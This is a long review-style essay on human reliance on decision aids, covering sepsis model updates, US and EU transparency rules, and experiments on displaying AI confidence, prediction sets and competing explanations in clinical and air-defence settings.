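Here *D* is the loss on only the cases the old model got right, and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise those new errors. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more. A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee safety. In the doctor example, a 98% accurate model makes two errors per 100 patients. Even if both are new errors, the compatibility score is 93/95, or about 0.98, and both could still be among the elderly patients she trusts it with.

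An update could disrupt clinicians more or less than it disrupted workers in the game. Workers saw the result of every decision at once, whereas a clinician may wait hours to learn whether a patient had sepsis, so relearning should take longer. But Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and a sepsis model's errors may be so irregular that clinicians never learn a pattern that an update could disrupt. Clinicians can also examine the patient, so they don't have to rely on the model alone.

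The two versions of Epic's model are a plausible example of this pattern. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already suspected an infection. An earlier study cited by Dutta and colleagues found that version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. Nurses could reasonably have concluded that the alert usually came too late to help. Version 2 depends less on the doctor's suspicions. Across the four health systems, its AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 on a similar test. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, and a nurse who still assumed that alerts came too late would lose that time.

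Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, because they vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell within this period. Wong, Currey and colleagues had no such restriction for version 1, so staff who switched would have had no reason to expect it.

### Would a label help?

Bansal and colleagues compared different kinds of update, not announced and unannounced ones, so their results do not show that a notice would have helped the workers. In a later study, *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) looked at whether people notice a model change that isn't announced. Online participants each completed eight searches for matches to historical photographs, using face-recognition software that chose at random between a 2017 model and a 2021 model without telling them. The researchers also followed ten regular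 users of a Civil War photo site for two weeks, while the users could switch between an old and a new model.

People found it hard to notice the changes, but the changes still affected their behaviour and performance. People also developed conflicting theories about how the models differed. These findings are a good argument for an explicit notice, although the study's task, matching old photographs, is very different from intensive care.

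Users may also keep their first impression of a model after it improves. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people who began with an overconfident system continued to misjudge when to rely on it after it had become well calibrated. If the same is true in hospitals, just labeling an alert "Version 2" would do little for nurses who had learned to ignore version 1. They would also need to know what had improved and where the model was still weak.

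### The US rule and the proposal to remove it

In January 2024 the US health department's technology office, ONC (2024), published a rule called HTI-1. It requires companies that sell certified health-record software to describe the predictive tools they supply with it. The department wanted clinicians to have a consistent set of information for judging whether an algorithm is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The rule lists 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, in nine groups:

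- the developer, funding and type of output
- the intended use, patients and users
- uses the developer warns against, and known risks
- the training data and input features
- steps to ensure fairness
- the external validation process
- measures of performance
- monitoring after installation, including local results
- the process and frequency of updates

People often call the result a "model card". It would answer most of the questions that a sepsis score leaves open, but its update entry describes how often the developer changes the model, so a user couldn't tell from it whether the model changed last week. The rule also requires only that certain users can look up the card, so the alert itself doesn't have to show any of this information.

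In December 2025 the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the model-card requirements. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, gave the public until 27 February 2026 to comment. The office still listed it as a proposed rule in August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep the model-card feature until the rule is final. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the obligation would end on the day the final rule is published.

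According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ASTP/ONC's reasons are that nobody has shown the cards to be clinically useful and that the White House wants less AI regulation. The office also expects lower costs for developers and providers. But Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* points out that the requirements, though narrow, are among the only federal transparency rules for AI in health care.

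The point about usefulness is fair for doctors, few of whom will read 31 entries before treating a patient. But the card's main readers are more likely to be the people who decide whether to install a model and what threshold to use. They need it because, as Wong, Currey and colleagues note, many hospitals install sepsis tools without testing them first. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so the cards had been compulsory for about a year when ASTP/ONC proposed to remove them, which was little time to demonstrate a benefit to patients. The Michigan validation also gives a reason to keep some obligation to publish, since hospitals widely used a model that missed two thirds of cases at Michigan even though customers had access to Epic's own figures.

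### The EU's rules

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisations that use it clear instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and maintenance, including software updates. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it.

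The US rule is more specific about what a developer must disclose, but Article 14 of the EU law goes further on what the user must be able to do. A developer could satisfy the US rule with a complete card that no clinician ever opens. An alert whose users could not tell what its score meant would be harder to defend under Article 14. Neither law requires a version number on the alert itself, and Article 14, like the Pentagon's interface rules, leaves the layout to the designer.

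The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage. The later date covers AI in products subject to other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and would probably apply to most sepsis models.

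### What belongs on the alert

A clinician with a possible sepsis case needs information that could change the next few minutes. The training population and the version number rarely do, because they are the same for every patient on the ward. The following lines would be more useful. The wording is invented, but the first three use Michigan's figures and Epic's advice:

| Line on the alert | When it appears | What the clinician can do |
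|---|---|---|
| "13 in 100 patients flagged here have sepsis" | Always | Examine the patient before starting treatment |
| "No blood count yet: score unreliable" | In the first hour, until the result arrives | Disregard a low score and speed up the test |
| "New model since 11 November: alerts may come earlier" | For some weeks after the change | Stop dismissing alerts on past experience |
| "Alerts muted until 16:00" | While alerts are muted | Keep watching without waiting for another alert |

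The last line matters because many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alarm can hide a later correct alert, and the screen then looks the same as it would for a patient whose score had stayed low.

Nobody appears to have tested these lines on clinicians. Clinicians may stop noticing lines that are always displayed, as participants did with the word "Verify" in Skitka's simulation, so three of the four appear only when something is unusual. The change notice also has to describe a difference that staff can act on, because "Updated to version 2.1" wouldn't tell them what to do differently.

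The other details about the model should be one click away: the exact version and its settings, the training data, the definition of sepsis, the threshold, and the results and date of the last local test. The software should also save the version with every alert. Otherwise, staff who investigate a missed case months later may examine a model that was not running at the time.

Someone at the hospital also has to monitor the daily number of alerts, because the "13 in 100" can go out of date as quickly as it did in 2020. That person needs the authority to switch the alerts off. While the alerts are off, clinicians should see "Sepsis alerts off since 9 April" where an alert would have been. Otherwise, they may take the absence of an alert to mean that the patient is at low risk.

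## Experiments on showing an aid's confidence

A confidence score can differ from one patient to the next, unlike a line such as "13 in 100 patients flagged here have sepsis", which is the same on every alert. In principle, the score could therefore help a clinician tell correct alerts from false ones. Researchers have tested such scores since the 1980s on pilots, ward managers, trivia players and hundreds of online volunteers, with conflicting results.

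The results conflict partly because researchers measure three different things: how much people trust the aid (usually by their own rating), how willing they are to follow it (how often their answers match its advice), and how often they decide correctly. If people follow an aid more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, their decisions may be no better.

### Graded alarms, icing and combat identification

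An ordinary alarm is either on or off. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms with several levels, which indicated how likely it was that something needed attention. Participants had a main tracking task, but also had to watch four numbers and decide whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system gave its estimate through the colour of a light or the wording of a spoken alarm. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their workload. Later studies of AI rarely test this benefit because their participants have only one task.

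The best result with trained operators comes from aviation. Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two problems call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can stall. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter reported an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that diagnosed icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display of its current confidence. The pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls from icing, estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. They could weigh the aid's confidence against the aircraft's behaviour after that first response, which gave them new evidence about the diagnosis.

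Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a combat identification aid that queried a target's transponder and replied "friend" or "unknown". In a simulated combat task, 24 participants used the aid at different levels of reliability, and half of them knew the level. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. Participants who trusted the aid's replies more also relied on them more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance, so an operator can know how reliable an aid is and still not act on that knowledge.

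In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways to display an aid's reliability. They showed it as a pie chart or a random mesh, either combined with the target's identity in one symbol or placed apart from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined symbol. They also told targets apart better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still scenes, this held only at lower reliability levels. The advantage of the combined symbol counts against giving every value its own place on the screen, which is the simplest form of separation. The combined symbol still showed identity and reliability as two values, but participants could see both in one place.

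### Why "unknown" needs its own figure

The reply "friend" is almost always right, but "unknown" leaves several explanations open, as silence did for the coastal contact. Suppose that 80% of friends answer, enemies never do, and there are no civilians. The same aid then gives these results among two different sets of 100 targets:

| | 50 friends, 50 enemies | 90 friends, 10 enemies |
|---|---:|---:|
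| "Friend" replies, all correct | 40 | 72 |
| "Unknown" replies for friends | 10 | 18 |
| "Unknown" replies for enemies | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy if "unknown" counts as "enemy" | 90% | 82% |
| Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy | 83% | 36% |

The aid's overall accuracy falls by only eight percentage points between the two columns, but a soldier who shot at every "unknown" would hit mostly enemies in the first case and mostly friends in the second. A display that showed only "82% reliable" would hide this difference. The display needs separate figures for "friend" and "unknown", and the figure for "unknown" has to change with the mix of friends and enemies nearby.

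### A score that changes reliance but not accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to make 40 income predictions each with a model's help. People were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the model about 75%. When the display included the model's confidence, participants followed the model more often when its confidence was high than when it was low, as a designer would want, but their accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because people and the model made mistakes on the same cases.

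An example with similar figures shows how this can happen. An aid gives advice on 100 cases. On 50 clear cases it shows 90% confidence and is right 45 times. On 50 hard cases it shows 60% confidence and is right 30 times. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, and it is right 75 times in all. A person working alone is right on 35 of the clear cases and 30 of the hard ones, or 65 in all.

Without scores, suppose this person follows the aid every time and gets 75 cases right. With scores, the person follows it only on the clear cases and decides the hard ones alone. That gives 45 + 30 = 75 again. Reliance on the aid has halved, but accuracy is the same. The result depends on how good the person is at the hard cases:

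| Person's own accuracy on hard cases | Right if always following the aid | Right if following it only at 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 75 | 70 |
| 60% | 75 | 75 |
| 80% | 75 | 85 |

The score can still help someone who knows nothing that the aid doesn't, if that person would otherwise overrule it at random. In the original example, a person who overruled the aid in a random half of all cases would be right 70 times. Overruling it only on the hard cases raises this to 75, which is no better than always accepting the advice. To do better than the aid alone, the person must be right more often than the aid when its confidence is low, which requires knowing something the aid does not.

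A participant in an income experiment usually has only the facts the model has already used, whereas a radar operator might know that an airliner left late or be able to call the aircraft by radio.

### A calibrated score that cannot find the errors

The example also depends on the aid giving lower scores to the cases it is more likely to get wrong, which even a perfectly calibrated aid may not do.

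*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The question writers designed the questions so that people and AI would have different strengths, and mixed teams did better than either alone. But when players and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right. For example, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

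Players learned more from the agents' records. A team could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own, and an agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team would do so. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, although most of their muting decisions came later than ideal.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured calibration separately from the ability to find errors. In their puzzle, a person who can see a target pattern describes a piece, and an AI that can see only the pieces chooses one and places it. GPT-4.1's raw probabilities for its choices averaged 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities corrected the overconfidence by bringing the average down to 53%, but it didn't make errors easier to find. The AUROC, here the chance that a correct placement scores higher than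 a wrong one, went from 0.64 to 0.62.

The model's uncertainty estimates were especially poor with look-alikes. When the researchers surrounded the target with similar pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the estimated uncertainty barely changed. The model's confidence tended to stay high but shift to a single wrong piece. An aircraft classifier with this weakness could be most misleading about the airliners that look most like bombers on radar.

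Poelitz and colleagues then asked 210 people to judge recorded placements and choose whether to accept or question each one. Each participant saw one kind of message:

| What participants saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
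| The description, with doubt expressed when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The description helped because participants could compare the piece with the instruction. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them, which no real system could do. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty to position the same words, participants were worse at telling right placements from wrong ones than with the description alone. In this test, that uncertainty separated right from wrong no better than chance, so the doubt also discouraged participants from accepting good placements. The participants were judging recordings and their choices had no consequences, but the comparison strongly supports testing a score before displaying it.

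### Learning to correct a misleading score

A confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones may still use a misleading scale. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 online participants an animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue to whether the AI was "right". The AI was right half the time, and participants got feedback after every judgement.

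| Type of score | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low confidence means probably right | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for a scale that was too high or too low within 50 trials. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of participants who used it were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

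Li and Steyvers model this learning with an equation that relates the displayed confidence, *c*, to a participant's belief that the AI is right, *v*:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how much the participant's belief depends on the score. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the gap between the participant's belief and the outcome.

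At the start, the average participant had *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and so treated a score of 60% as a 71% chance and a score of 90% as an 89% chance. By the end, participants with the overconfident AI had an average *b* of −1.9 and a *w* of about 2.8, so they treated a score of 60% as a chance of about 32% and a score of 90% as near certainty. They had become more sceptical of the AI in general but responded more strongly to differences in its scores.

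These conditions were much easier than an operator's. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas an air-defence crew may never find out what a contact was. The scale stayed the same throughout, and the studies cited in *Rel-A.I* suggest that relearning after an update could be slower. Because participants had no independent information, the experiment tested whether they could interpret a score, not whether a person and an AI would make better decisions together.

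### Scores for words, steps or whole answers

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much less certain than others, so one score for the whole answer may hide the weak point. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

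Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step did not significantly change agreement, but they reduced checking. Participants who saw the scores clicked links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

Participants' ratings of their confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between groups, so a study that measured only trust would have found no effect. Measuring only agreement would have shown an effect of word shading but missed the drop in checking, which could be more dangerous. A crew that sees a confidence score beside each step of an identification might feel that someone has already checked it and skip the radio call.

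Each level of detail used its own method of calculating and drawing uncertainty, which weakens the comparison. The step scores appeared in a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, and the diagram may have led participants to check less. The scores may also have been poor. The researchers chose them to reflect current practice, in which language models are often overconfident even about wrong answers.

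### Forecasts for nurse scheduling

A display can also show confidence as a range. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested three ways of displaying forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. The first showed the forecast alone, the second added a shaded band that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and the third added both the band and a comparison of past forecasts with what happened. The 16 participants worked at a hospital, 12 of them as ward managers or assistant managers.

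Participants often misread the bands, although an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, penalising both wrong days and missed ones. In the version with the band but no past forecasts, participants averaged 0.38 when asked on which days the demand forecast was most certain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the absence forecast was least certain. They scored at least 0.94 in every version when asked which days needed action.

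Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the forecast alone and 3.94 with the band. Adding past performance brought it to 4.44, which was not significantly different from either. Answers to the questions that all three versions shared did not change significantly.

The questions tested chart reading, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong staffing plan, so the results don't show whether lower confidence with equally good answers is a drawback. An unsure manager might delay a decision or ignore the forecast. But if the forecasts really were uncertain, a confidence rating of 5.00 may have been too high. To find out, researchers would need to compare the managers' staffing decisions with the demand that followed.

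### The case against scores, and the reply

The strongest evidence against displaying scores comes from experiments that compare showing them with showing only the aid's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two such experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, with an AI that was right on 60% of the problems. In the first, 100 people solved visual puzzles. Those without AI got 25% right, and the groups with AI got between 54% and 61%. The group that saw the AI's probability for each possible answer did best, but the differences between the AI groups were not significant.

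In the second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Those who saw probabilities with the AI's answer got 47% right, and those who saw only the answer got 48.5%. Both groups would have got 60% by copying the AI every time. On average, people who saw probabilities accepted fewer of the AI's correct answers (55% compared with 62.5%) but corrected more of its mistakes (35% compared with 27.5%), which suggests that the probabilities may have made them more sceptical in general.

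Cohen and colleagues also tried a rule on the results of the visual puzzles. It accepted the AI's top answer when that answer's probability was well above the second's, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The researchers devised the rule afterwards, so it might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that participants missed. A designer could reasonably conclude that software should use the AI's confidence score to decide which cases to send to a person, and not display the score.

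Scores can also discourage people from accepting good advice, as the model's uncertainty did in the puzzle study, or from checking bad advice, as the step scores did with the medical questions. They take up screen space too.

The counterargument is that many of these experiments tested weak scores, or people who had little to add. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, show how much the quality of a score can matter. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right answers had high labels and wrong answers had low ones, but by only 2 when the labels were reversed. With the reversed labels, people more often gave up a correct answer for wrong advice, and more often kept a wrong answer when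 the advice was right.

That experiment had no condition without labels, so it can't show that good labels are better than none. Its good labels also matched the correctness of the answer every time, which is unrealistic. McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment is better evidence for displaying confidence, because it compared changing confidence with a fixed reliability figure and counted stalls, the errors that mattered. Its pilots were experienced, had evidence of their own, and could act on it.

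Some researchers question whether the displayed score should be accurate. Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. If people give too little weight to good advice, an inflated score could correct for that. But an operator might compare the score with a threshold in the rules, such as a minimum 0.95 probability of "hostile" before an attack, and an inflated score would then make some forbidden attacks appear permitted.

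Sending only low-confidence cases to a person still requires someone who knows more than the aid. An operator with the same information and less skill will answer the aid's hardest cases worse than the aid would have. If the operator can make a radio call or switch on another sensor, a low score can usefully prompt them to do so. Most participants in these experiments had no such option, so the results may understate how much a score could help a real crew. However, participants who answered the medical questions could look for more evidence, and one form of confidence display made them do so less.

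Designers can check both conditions before adding a score to a screen. They can use past cases to see whether the aid was wrong more often when its score was low. They can then ask operators to decide the low-score cases without the aid but with their usual sources. This comparison needs many cases. If the aid is right on 60% of them and operators on 70%, the difference in a test with 50 cases is only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. With 400 cases, it is about three standard errors.

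## Experiments on showing alternatives and second opinions

A low confidence score gives an operator a reason to doubt the aid's answer, but doesn't suggest what the right answer might be. A display can do that by also showing rival answers. Suppose a crew sees only the label "Missile" beside a fast contact. They will probably check its speed and course, find that both fit, and stop there, even though a jet returning to its carrier is also fast and also heads for the ships. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. With "Missile" and "Returning jet" side by side, the crew can see that speed and course fit both, and that they should ask the carrier whether it is expecting a jet.

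Researchers have tried several ways to give people a competing answer to consider. Some withheld the computer's answer until users had reached their own, some listed every plausible answer or the evidence for each, and some added another adviser.

### How an early suggestion steered pilots

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. For the remaining ten, the computer also suggested a route in each case before they began planning. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain.

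In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, this weakness produced a bad suggestion. The computer's route passed between two severe thunderstorms that might have grown together. One of the ten pilots who only drew routes chose that route, compared with three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who got one automatically. People often cite this result, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives *p* = 0.30 when comparing one in ten with four in ten.

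A case in which the computer's suggestion was reasonable gives firmer evidence that suggestions steer pilots' choices. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes chose the computer's path, which passed close to a storm. Only two of the ten who drew their own routes chose that path, and six kept farther away. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their comments help explain the difference. Those who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in near the storm, where they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots with a ready-made route mostly looked at it on the national map and saw that it was clear.

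In another case, the suggestions helped. Four of the ten pilots without them flew south of a storm into headwinds, a route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the 20 pilots who had suggestions took that route.

Some pilots who accepted the bad route to San Antonio had considered alternatives first. Nine of the ten who received it automatically worked out routes in more than one general direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and returned to the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better. An alternative therefore helps little if the operator judges it more strictly than the computer's suggestion.

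Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) added results from 27 airline dispatchers and concluded that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as which solution they pick.

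### Letting the computer criticise the user

A computer can avoid anchoring people by waiting until they have begun to form an answer, then flagging any problem it detects. A 2006 review by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes how the developers of ONCOCIN, a program that recommended treatments to doctors, adopted this design. Doctors had complained about having to override the program's advice, often over small differences, so the developers let them enter their own plan first and had the program comment only on differences that mattered.

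The best-known experiments come from blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack donated blood. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a program that monitors technologists' work on a case and displays a comment when it detects a mistake. Across four cases, technologists with the program made significantly fewer wrong identifications than those without decision support (*p* < 0.000005). The researchers published a longer evaluation in 1999.

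That comparison shows that criticism is better than no help, but a recommendation might be too. Another study by Guerlain's team, summarised by DRDC Valcartier, compared a critic with a version that did part of the work itself. When a case fell outside the computer's knowledge, technologists made more errors with the partly automated version, whether or not they knew the computer's strategy. The team suggested that some users lacked the knowledge to spot the problem, while others were wrong about what its knowledge covered because the computer gave them no regular feedback on their own work.

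AIDA also included a checklist of the steps needed to solve a case, so some of its benefit may have come from the checklist. Critics also have drawbacks. DRDC Valcartier describes a study in which repeated comments annoyed highly experienced designers, who expected the comments to stop once they had explained why they were breaking a rule. In another study, general practitioners sometimes accepted that a comment was relevant but strongly disagreed with its content.

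People can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Asking operators to answer first therefore protects them from bad advice partly by making them less likely to accept any advice.

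A critic works only if the user has time to do the work, so it suits a technologist examining a blood sample or a planner checking fixed targets before an attack better than a ship's crew with half a minute to decide.

### Listing every answer the aid cannot rule out

A prediction set lists every answer that remains plausible at a chosen error rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with almost any classifier, even one whose scores are not true probabilities.

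Suppose an air-defence classifier has scored 99 past contacts whose identity is now known, and the designer accepts an error rate of 10%. For each contact, the software subtracts the score of the true identity from one. A high result means that the classifier thought the truth unlikely. The software then sorts the 99 results and takes the one at this position, where *n* is the number of past contacts and *α* the error rate:

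(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) = 100 × 0.90 = 90th smallest

If the 90th smallest result is 0.85, the software lists every identity with a score of at least 0.15:

| Contact | Fighter | Airliner | Patrol aircraft | Helicopter | Prediction set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Airliner |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Fighter, airliner |
| C | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Fighter, airliner |

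A stricter error rate makes the sets longer. At 5%, the software would use the 95th smallest result. If that result were 0.92, the cut-off would fall to 0.08 and contact B's set would also include a patrol aircraft.

On average, at least 90% of such sets contain the right identity if new contacts resemble past ones. A classifier tested in peacetime may therefore lose that guarantee when a war starts.

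Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a set does not show how credible each item in it is. Contacts B and C have the same set, although B is more likely to be a fighter and C is very probably an airliner. They also stress that the guarantee holds across many cases, not for the individual case on the screen. Suppose that 90 of 100 contacts are airliners and ten are fighters. If the sets include the right identity for 87 of the airliners but only three of the fighters, they meet the 90% guarantee but omit the right identity for seven of the ten fighters.

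A set can be empty. If the classifier spread its score evenly over eight kinds of aircraft, each would get 0.125 and none would reach the cut-off. The classifier is most uncertain in this case, and a blank display would hide that.

### Do prediction sets improve decisions?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested 450 people on three tasks. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw prediction sets. The researchers adjusted the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three did. Participants did not see the model's ranking or scores.

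| Task | Model's top answer right | Sets containing the right answer | Average answers per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naming objects in photographs | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Naming the emotion in online comments | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Classifying names in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of three on all three tasks. In the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right with sets and 55.4% with lists. Speed did not differ consistently.

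This is good evidence that a list should change length with the model's uncertainty, but weaker evidence for showing alternatives. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer, and so showed no alternative. The experiment also had no group that saw only the model's top answer. On the emotion and name tasks, that answer alone was right more often than people were, even when they had help. Cresswell and colleagues also found that where the model was poor at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a battery, people tended to do worse with its help than without it.

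They then gave another group longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The drop is only a little more than one standard error and might be chance, but it fits the pattern that people do best with very short sets.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), by Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, compared prediction sets with single answers and lists of fixed length. On easy images, people shown prediction sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than people shown either alternative. Prediction sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were short. Single answers are least trustworthy on such images, so for an operator facing something unusual, this result is more encouraging than the average.

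Both experiments measured how often people were right, which may miss the main reason to show an alternative. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a skin condition that is probably psoriasis but could be melanoma. A doctor may be right to investigate melanoma first, because a delay would do so much harm. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, that decision counts as a mistake in a simple tally of correct answers. Hullman and colleagues also mention recent work showing that prediction sets are ideal for someone who wants to make the worst outcome as mild as possible. That could suit the doctor, but it is less helpful to a crew for whom both firing at an airliner and ignoring an attacker would be disastrous. The crew also need to know how likely the aircraft is to be an airliner or an attacker.

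### Evidence for and against each explanation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed that decision aids should often leave out the recommendation. Most explainable AI gives an answer and then justifies it, so the user is still reacting to the computer's choice. In what Miller calls "evaluative AI", the software helps to rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, or the evidence that favours it over another.

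One way to improve on a plain list like the Navy prototype's is to show the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation would be under each explanation. For a fighter and an airliner, the weight of an observation *e* is

log₂(P(*e* | fighter) / P(*e* | airliner))

Each unit doubles the odds of a fighter, and each negative unit halves them. With invented probabilities, a display might show this:

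| Observation | Chance if a fighter | Chance if an airliner | Weight for "fighter" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Took off from a shared airfield | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No answer to radio warnings | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Steady climb | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3 |

The weights add up to −2. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, the odds of a fighter are now one to four, or 20%. A label reading "Airliner, 80%" would give the same conclusion, but the table also shows that this conclusion depends on the climb. If someone had misread the altitude, the chance of a fighter would be 67% on the remaining evidence, so the altitude is the reading to check. The weights can be added only if the observations are independent given the aircraft's identity. A program that gave separate weights to "steady climb" and "rising altitude" would count the same fact twice.

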